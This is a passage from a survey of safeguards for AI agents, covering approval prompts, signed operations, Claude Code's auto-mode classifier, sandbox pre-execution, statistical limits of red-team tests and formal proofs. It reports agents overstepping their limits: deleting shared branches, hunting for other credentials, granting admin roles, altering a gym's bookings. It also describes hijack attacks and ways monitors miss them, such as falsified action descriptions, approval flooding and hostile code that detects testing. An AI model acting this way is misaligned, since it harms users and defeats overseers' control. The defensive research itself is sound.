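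The approver also needs an accurate description of the action. In one example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user wants a report emailed to their boss, and a hijacked agent adds a blind copy to an attacker. The researchers gave this case to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when the agent wrote the description and left out the blind copy, but refused it when trusted software generated the description from the tool call. Over the full set of attacks, this change raised the share caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study didn't test human approvers, so it doesn't show how much a better description would help them.

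### SUDP: signing one exact operation

To stop a hijacked agent from misusing a credential that it can't see, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe a custodian that uses a credential only when it holds the user's signature on the exact operation. They write an operation as

o = (act, bind, valid)

| Part | Fields | Possible values in the report task |
|---|---|---|
| act | Type, target and scope | Use the mail credential to send file S to Alice |
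| bind | Who may redeem the approval, and who may receive an exported secret | The custodian may redeem it, and nobody receives the credential |
| valid | Expiry and number of uses | Ten minutes, one use |

An approval then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes the operation o. The custodian adds r, a random value that it will accept only once.
2. Trusted software on the user's device displays o. If the user approves, the device computes β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)) and signs it. H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label marks what the signature is for.
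3. The custodian recalculates β from the operation it received, then checks the signature, the expiry time and whether r is unused.
4. If everything matches, the custodian unlocks the mail credential and sends the message. The agent receives only the result.

If the agent replaces Alice with Bob after the user signs, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. The scope can include a hash of the report, so editing the report also invalidates the signature. The custodian uses up r even when a check fails, so an attacker can't keep retrying one approval. The custodian also needs a key from the user's device to decrypt the credential, so a thief who copies the custodian's stored data can't use the credential.

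SUDP depends on the device displaying everything that matters in o and encoding o exactly as the custodian does. The user can allow unlimited uses until the expiry time, which Yu and colleagues suggest for low-risk jobs such as reading an inbox. This means fewer prompts, but a hijacked agent can then repeat the operation any number of times.

### Agent libOS: approval as an extra condition

*Agent libOS*, whose single-use releases of restricted data appeared earlier, doesn't let an approval stand in for a missing permission. In simplified form, an operation runs only if

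permission ∧ task limit ∧ budget ∧ (policy or human approval)

where ∧ means "and". If the assistant has no permission to change payroll records, the user can't create that permission by clicking "yes" on a prompt. Someone has to change the grant separately. This is less convenient, but it prevents a tired user from widening the grant by accident.

Agent libOS reserves the release while it prepares the message. Immediately before sending, it rechecks every detail the release is tied to, including the data's labels and a deadline. If the mail service never replies, the release stays used up, because the message may have gone out. The release becomes available again only if there is proof that sending never began. This prevents the assistant from using one approval to send the message twice, though the user may have to approve the same message again.

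### AP2: approving a purchase in advance

A purchase involves several companies, and each needs evidence that the user agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through signed *mandates*. Google developed AP2 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs the checkout. A checkout mandate then shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so neither would match if the price changed. The user must consent through software that doesn't use a language model.

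If the user is present, they see the finished checkout and approve it. Otherwise they approve a range of purchases in advance by signing an *open* mandate, a set of constraints such as one pair of headphones for under $100. The mandate also includes the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable pair, it signs the specific purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the constraints. AP2 recommends giving the mandate the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.

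After using an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a signed rejection of the first attempt. This rule should prevent the double purchase that two valid tokens allowed. But it depends on the shopping agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. If a hijacked agent broke the rule, a payment company would have to detect the violation.

SUDP, Agent libOS and AP2 make it difficult to run something the user didn't approve. They don't protect the user who sees an accurate description of a harmful action and approves it anyway.

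### How often people notice a dangerous request

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most prompts are for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Sixty-two percent of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off, which suggests that many users find the prompts a nuisance.

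To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode.

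| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts closely because they see so many. However, each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

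Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed more than four in five commands even early on. Showing fewer prompts would probably help, but these results give little reason to expect that it would be enough. The testers were also a poor backstop for the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

### How auto mode decides

With recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan. Anthropic described the original design in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents the current one. An action goes through these steps:

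1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost any code, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier.
2. Most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review. The user can inspect the edits through version control.
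3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else. Its first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the decision.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

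A separate scanner examines web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removed tool results so that planted instructions couldn't reach it. As a result, if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. The current version also receives the project's standing instructions. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and gives the classifier the result.

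When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier reviews the task before the second agent starts and reviews that agent's actions after it finishes. If the classifier finds a problem with those actions, it adds a warning to the report that the first agent receives but doesn't withhold the report.

### The March error rates

Anthropic's March tests show what the slower second stage gains and loses:

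| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most unnecessary interruptions, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those 52 actions came from real sessions.

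With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. 17% of 52 is about nine misses. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's miss rate on overreaching actions is about 9% to 30%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If unnoticed overreach is also harder for a classifier to recognise, the real miss rate is higher than the measured one.

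### Whether the user's consent covers the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

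Three of the Anthropic incidents described earlier, and one about access to billing, show how a request can fall short of consent:

| What the user wanted | What the agent tried | What the consent didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete branches on the shared server | Deleting anything beyond the user's local copies |
| A task that then hit a login error | Search for other credentials | Using access that may have been meant for another task |
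| "Cancel my job" | Delete the job with the closest name | That particular job, which might belong to someone else |
| Read-only access to billing | Assign a role with full administrative control | Any power to make changes |

The billing case is the easiest, because the request rules out what the agent tried. The others depend on what the user would have said if asked. The first user did ask the agent to delete old branches, and the only doubt is how far that request extends, which a list of dangerous commands can't determine. SUDP avoids the problem by making the user sign the details, but auto mode is meant to spare users from doing that.

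By default, auto mode treats everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. The current rules require that agreement to be more specific. If the classifier blocks a force-push, "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block. The user has to name the specific danger, such as the branch, and the approval normally covers only one action. This resembles the binding in SUDP, except that a model still has to interpret the user's words.

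Similarly, if the user says "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a formal deny rule for anything that must never happen.

### How much the evidence supports auto mode

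Anthropic designed the tester study, sells the product and benefits when its agents work longer without interruption. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and people might read a command more carefully if it would delete their own work, so the 13.6% probably doesn't represent all users. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the study's weaknesses would have to be severe to reverse it. The study is good evidence that the classifier beats a person who is clicking through prompts, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who stops to examine a change to a live database.

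Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the tester study but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own modes and may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

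The classifier did less well in outside testing by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its overall miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the near-zero injection rates in the same announcement.

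*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of auto mode available in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because its classifier never reviewed file edits in the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

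Ji and colleagues note that their requests differ greatly from Anthropic's ordinary traffic, so the 81% miss rate doesn't contradict the 17%. Auto mode has also changed since April. But it still allows most edits in the project folder without review, and the 81% fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier is poor at judging consent.

A classifier's mistakes can also be systematic. If it misreads "clean up", it may do so for thousands of users on the same day, whereas a tired person misses things more or less at random. An attacker can test attacks on a copy of the product until one gets through.

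### Approving plans instead of steps

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to them than to individual commands. A plan is easier to judge because it shows the purpose of each step, and the user sees it before becoming absorbed in other work. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

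A plan also leaves many details open. Approving "clean up the repository, then publish the new version" doesn't settle which branches to delete. In Claude Code, a user who approves a plan also chooses between auto mode and manual approval for the edits that follow, so the plan doesn't replace later checks. SUDP can go further by covering an ordered list of exact operations with one signature, which suits a batch of ten known payments but not a task in which the agent discovers the next step as it works.

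When one approval covers many actions, it can hide a harmful action among the good ones. An attacker who controls the agent can instead send so many separate requests that the user eventually gives in. Kodathala and colleagues limited the number of requests in their approval system, but this attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

### Running the command before approving it

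The command `make clean` normally deletes files that the computer can regenerate, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code too, and the command looks the same to an approver either way. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which runs a command before deciding whether to keep its changes. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files it changed and where it tried to connect. A model compares this record with the user's request. Caper then either keeps the changes or restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

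Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 coding tasks where a careless approach does harm, and on 102 where the harm is hidden in a program that the user asks the agent to run. Each hidden-harm task had a harmless version with the same request and command. All the agents used the GLM-5.3-Flash model.

| Approver | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-harm tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
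| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper with the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode used GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier here, so its figures don't measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper used the same model as its approver, so the comparison is fair, and the difference in results comes from the evidence the model was given. When the approver had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, harm was even lower, at 3.9%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

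The decision also has to come before the changes take effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent a summary of its changes and lets it undo them. In Wu and colleagues' hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid changes in only 66 of 102 runs, and 36 runs (35.3%) still ended in harm.

Because Caper blocks the network, it needs another method for any task that has to send something. A hostile program could detect that it is running in a test and delay its attack, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to Caper. For local work, though, being able to undo an action seems a better safeguard than another approval prompt, because a wrong decision does much less harm.

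### Saving human review for high stakes

Claude Code users can write rules that require a person's approval for particular actions even in auto mode, such as the production changes that Anthropic wants people to review. These rules reserve people's attention for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious or permanent, but someone has to identify those actions in advance.

In the report task, the assistant could read the approved records and write drafts without asking, since the user can discard a bad draft. It should ask for approval before sending the report outside the organisation. The user should see Alice's full address and the exact file in a display that the assistant can't alter, and the approval should cover only that message. If the report contains confidential figures, a colleague who knows which ones Alice may see could be a better reviewer than a user who has been approving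 requests all afternoon.

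## Testing and proving that the limits hold

A manager at the company that runs the report assistant might ask whether it could still send confidential figures to a stranger. Saying only that tests found no problems is a weak answer. A stronger answer would provide *assurance*, which is a stated claim together with evidence that it holds under stated assumptions. Here the claim might be that confidential files leave the company only in messages to people permitted to read them. The assumptions would include correct labels, an accurate address directory, and a monitor that no program can bypass.

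Writing the assumptions down also shows when the evidence no longer supports the claim. If the company adds a calendar tool that emails invitations, the claim needs new evidence, even though the mail tool hasn't changed.

### What an agent did and what it could have done

A test records the effects an agent produced. Its permissions usually allow many more. Zhou and Zhang require a policy to permit every effect that the controls allow, α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. If O is the set of effects that occurred during testing, a clean test establishes only

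α(O) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

O is part of E(M(P)), and often a very small part. For example, an assistant with permission to email anyone can send every report to Alice in a thousand tests and pass them all.

Ordinary runs also rarely include the timeouts and simultaneous requests that expose coordination failures. Zhou and Zhang propose test environments that create these conditions deliberately, for example by revoking a grant while two agents are retrying a purchase. Testers would count blocked attempts, violations that got through, and permitted plans the controls wrongly rejected. They would also look for permissions the agent held but never used.

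In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran four models on AgentDojo's messaging tasks with no policy checks, and every model resisted all 105 attacks in each of three formats. To simulate an injection that the model always follows, they then changed the software so that any model that read the attacker's text received it as its task.

| Model | Ordinary attacks that succeeded, no policy | Forced attacks that succeeded, no policy | Forced attacks that succeeded, with policy |
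|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 37.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 26.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |

Without a policy, only the models' trained resistance prevented many of these attacks. The policy stopped them even when the model obeyed the attacker, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. Of the 2,940 runs with the policy, AgentDojo's scorer counted 29 as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 and found no violation.

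### What zero successes can show

In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, no attack on Claude Code's auto mode succeeded in 720 attempts per model. That doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

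For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and ten runs of one scenario may all turn out the same way. A standard correction replaces n with

720 / (1 + 9ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

| Correlation between runs | Effective number of attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
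| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Testers can't tell from a clean result which row applies, because every run had the same outcome. A cautious tester would therefore assume that up to about 4% of similar scenarios could contain an attack that works reliably. To bring that bound below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 independent scenarios without a successful attack.

Garby and colleagues take this cautious approach in their tests of LLMbda, the small label-tracking programming language for agents. With two of their three models, the agent resisted the attack in all 141 runs of one group of banking tests. The tests ran each of 47 pairings of a task with an attack three times, so Garby and colleagues based the 95% interval for the resistance rate on 47 cases, which gave 92.4% to 100%. Treating all 141 runs as independent would have raised the lower end to 97.3%.

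They also kept this group apart from 97 easier pairings, in which the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain. A high score on those is weak evidence that the label checks work. A plan can occasionally include such a call, however. When the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions, the model once wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so the text in the file could determine which tool ran. With CaMeL's policy checks off, two attacks succeeded this way.

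None of these bounds covers new kinds of attack, because the testers' scenarios didn't include them. Repeating the old attacks more times would lower the bounds but provide no evidence about new kinds.

Published tests also cover some attacks much better than others. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 benchmarks and 22 studies that attacked agents and released code or data. Most of the evidence concerned attacks through prompts, memory or tools, usually against a single agent. There was less evidence on long tasks, complex groups of agents and attacks that involve the agent's dealings with people, and few studies tested defences against attackers who adapt. The review left out attack studies that released no code or data, and these may fill some of the gaps.

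### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every run of a system, including attacks nobody has thought of. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the system, so its guarantee applies to the real software only as far as the software matches the model.

**LLMbda.** Garby and colleagues' noninterference theorem, which covers every LLMbda program, compares two starting states that differ only in data an observer may not see. Each state leads to a range of visible outcomes, with probabilities μ and ν. The theorem guarantees that some third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, satisfies

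μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω

for every outcome. If the program always finishes, μ and ν must be identical, and the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, they can differ only to a limited extent:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2

Δ is the statistical distance between the two, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and d is the probability that the program doesn't finish. If a policy check stopped the agent in 2% of runs with one secret and 4% with another, the distance would be at most 0.03.

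The proof holds whatever the language model writes, even if an attacker controls the model completely. It also covers the interpreter that runs the agent.

The theorem assumes that all data sources are part of the program. In the banking tests they were, because the researchers had simulated the bank account in LLMbda. The theorem would not cover a real bank's server. Developers also have to label the sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. Even then, the agent can endorse untrusted data. Both successful attacks in the banking tests involved the same task. The user told the agent to pay whatever a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the labels blocked the attack, but they would have blocked a legitimate payment too.

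**CaMeLoT.** Nikolaou and colleagues verify one plan at a time, before any tool runs. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states, one for each point in the program, and marks each state with facts such as which tool the plan is calling and where the arguments came from. The rules are in computation tree logic, which describes what must hold along every possible path. In this notation, AG means "always, on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". For the report task, the rules could include:

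AG(send_email → recipient_trusted)

AG(send_email → review_called)

AF(send_email)

The first rule requires a trusted recipient, the second requires the review to come before any email, and the third requires the plan to send the report eventually. A monitor that checks individual calls can't enforce the third rule, because when a plan never sends the report, there is no offending call to block.

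A program called a model checker searches all the paths through the plan and, if a rule fails, returns a path that breaks it. CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches and loops and assumes the plan could go either way, so it may reject a safe plan because of a path that could never occur. But it won't miss a forbidden call on a path that could occur.

CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts that are unknown at the planning stage, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still checks those policies during execution. CaMeLoT also doesn't examine what happens inside a tool. If a mail tool secretly copies every message to its supplier, the supplier can receive the report even though the plan satisfies all three rules.

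Nikolaou and colleagues also had a model extract requirements from users' requests. It identified the necessary actions faithfully in 88 of 97 tasks. In the other nine, CaMeLoT could have verified the plan against requirements that didn't match the request.

**Language-based agent control.** Zhou and colleagues have the agent write its actions as programs in Haskell, a language whose types restrict what a program may do and what data it handles. Software checks the types before the program runs. In one example, an agent may add an entry to a bibliography only if the entry came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. A library fetches entries from DBLP and puts each one in a "Trusted" wrapper that no other code can create. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only wrapped entries, so a program that tries to write an invented entry fails the check.

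One proof shows that any property Haskell guarantees for correctly typed programs still holds when those programs call agents, provided that software checks the types of everything the agents generate. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that obtains a program from the model, checks its types and runs it. The result is an ordinary program, so the existing guarantee applies.

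In a test on 100 topics, none of the 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. But the types can't guarantee that a paper is relevant or that DBLP's entry is correct. The theorem describes a program only by its visible tool calls, so it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from timing.

| System | What the proof establishes | What it leaves out |
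|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | Hidden data can't change visible results, except through whether the program finishes | Wrong labels, missing checks, careless endorsements, outside services |
| CaMeLoT | One plan follows its rules on every path | Exact values, current readers, the inner workings of tools |
| Language-based agent control | The language's guarantees extend to programs that agents write | Policies the types don't express, faults in the trusted library, timing |

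All three systems depend on people to decide what counts as trusted. If the company marks its address directory as trusted but an outsider can edit it, each system could let the report go to the outsider, and the system's proof would still hold. No check would fail, so the company would have to work out what had happened from its records.

### Reconstructing an action

To explain why an email went out, an investigator needs more than a copy of the tool call.

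| Question | What to record | Example from the report task |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The user and every agent that passed the request on | The user, through the assistant |
| Which grant applied? | The version in force when the agent acted | Send file S to Alice |
| Which sources mattered? | The origin and labels of the content and of each argument | The approved records, and the directory for Alice's address |
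| Who approved it? | The approver, the exact operation and whether the approval was still unused | The user, for one message |
| What happened? | The service's confirmation, or a note that the outcome is unknown | The mail service accepted the message |

Separate software should write these records, because a hijacked agent could falsify them. Even a record of every text in the model's context may not show which one led it to act. The agent's own explanation is also model output and may be wrong. Running the task again may not help, since the same prompt can lead to different actions. Tools can also have effects that the system doesn't monitor.

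*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published on 1 May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, gives a hypothetical example from procurement. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. It grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when the agent goes into service. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, then changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because each action took place under a trusted identity.

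This is another confused deputy, and an investigator would take longer to discover it if the log contained only identities and actions. Records of grants and sources would help the investigator see that no user had requested the contract changes.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected the guidance to an incident that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo. An investigator could find both changes in a complete log, but would need the user's request and the gym's rules to recognise them as violations.

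### What the security agencies ask for

The joint guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories. The table pairs each with some of the controls it recommends.

| Risk category | What can go wrong | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone impersonates it | Minimal permissions, a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials |
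| Design and configuration | The system relies on outdated permission checks or poorly separated agents | A fresh check for each request, isolation between agents |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows an attacker | Explicit prohibitions, adversarial testing, human approval for high-impact actions |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Approved lists of tools and versions, limits on resource use |
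| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Logs that agents can't alter, recorded chains of grants |

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the task is necessary. Sending confidential figures to an outside partner would clearly go against this advice, as would much of what companies already do with agents. The caution seems justified for agents that a determined attacker would want to control, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such an attacker would succeed. But an agent on a low-risk task can still do serious damage if its permissions are broad, so restricting tasks works only if access is limited too.

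The guidance illustrates its recommendations with scenarios but doesn't measure how well each control works. It says that existing evaluations can give different results when the wording changes slightly, and that they capture only part of real conditions. The resulting gaps, it says, can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

Narrow permissions and checks outside the model are the controls best supported by evidence from elsewhere, since systems such as FLOWSH stopped attacks even when the attacker controlled the model's output. Human approval has weaker support, because most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through. The guidance recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but this may add little if they all rely on the same false description, as the model approvers did in the study by Kodathala and colleagues.

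The guidance also refers readers to OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and memory poisoning. It recommends that developers limit an agent's autonomy as well as its permissions. A company can use the list to decide what to test, but Baek and colleagues caution that practitioner frameworks may include threats that nobody has systematically tried against working agents.

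The agencies cite *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends that organisations not trust a request merely because it comes from inside their own network, and that a policy decision point authorise access to each resource. The joint guidance applies this to agents by recommending identity and permission checks on every request. The principle is well established, but the NIST document predates today's agents and provides no evidence about how they behave.

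NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists it among the developments likely to raise compliance expectations, and advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". A company can use such records to show that it has installed a monitor and written a policy. To find out whether the assistant can still email Bob, an auditor would have to compare the mail permission the company issued with the grant the user approved.
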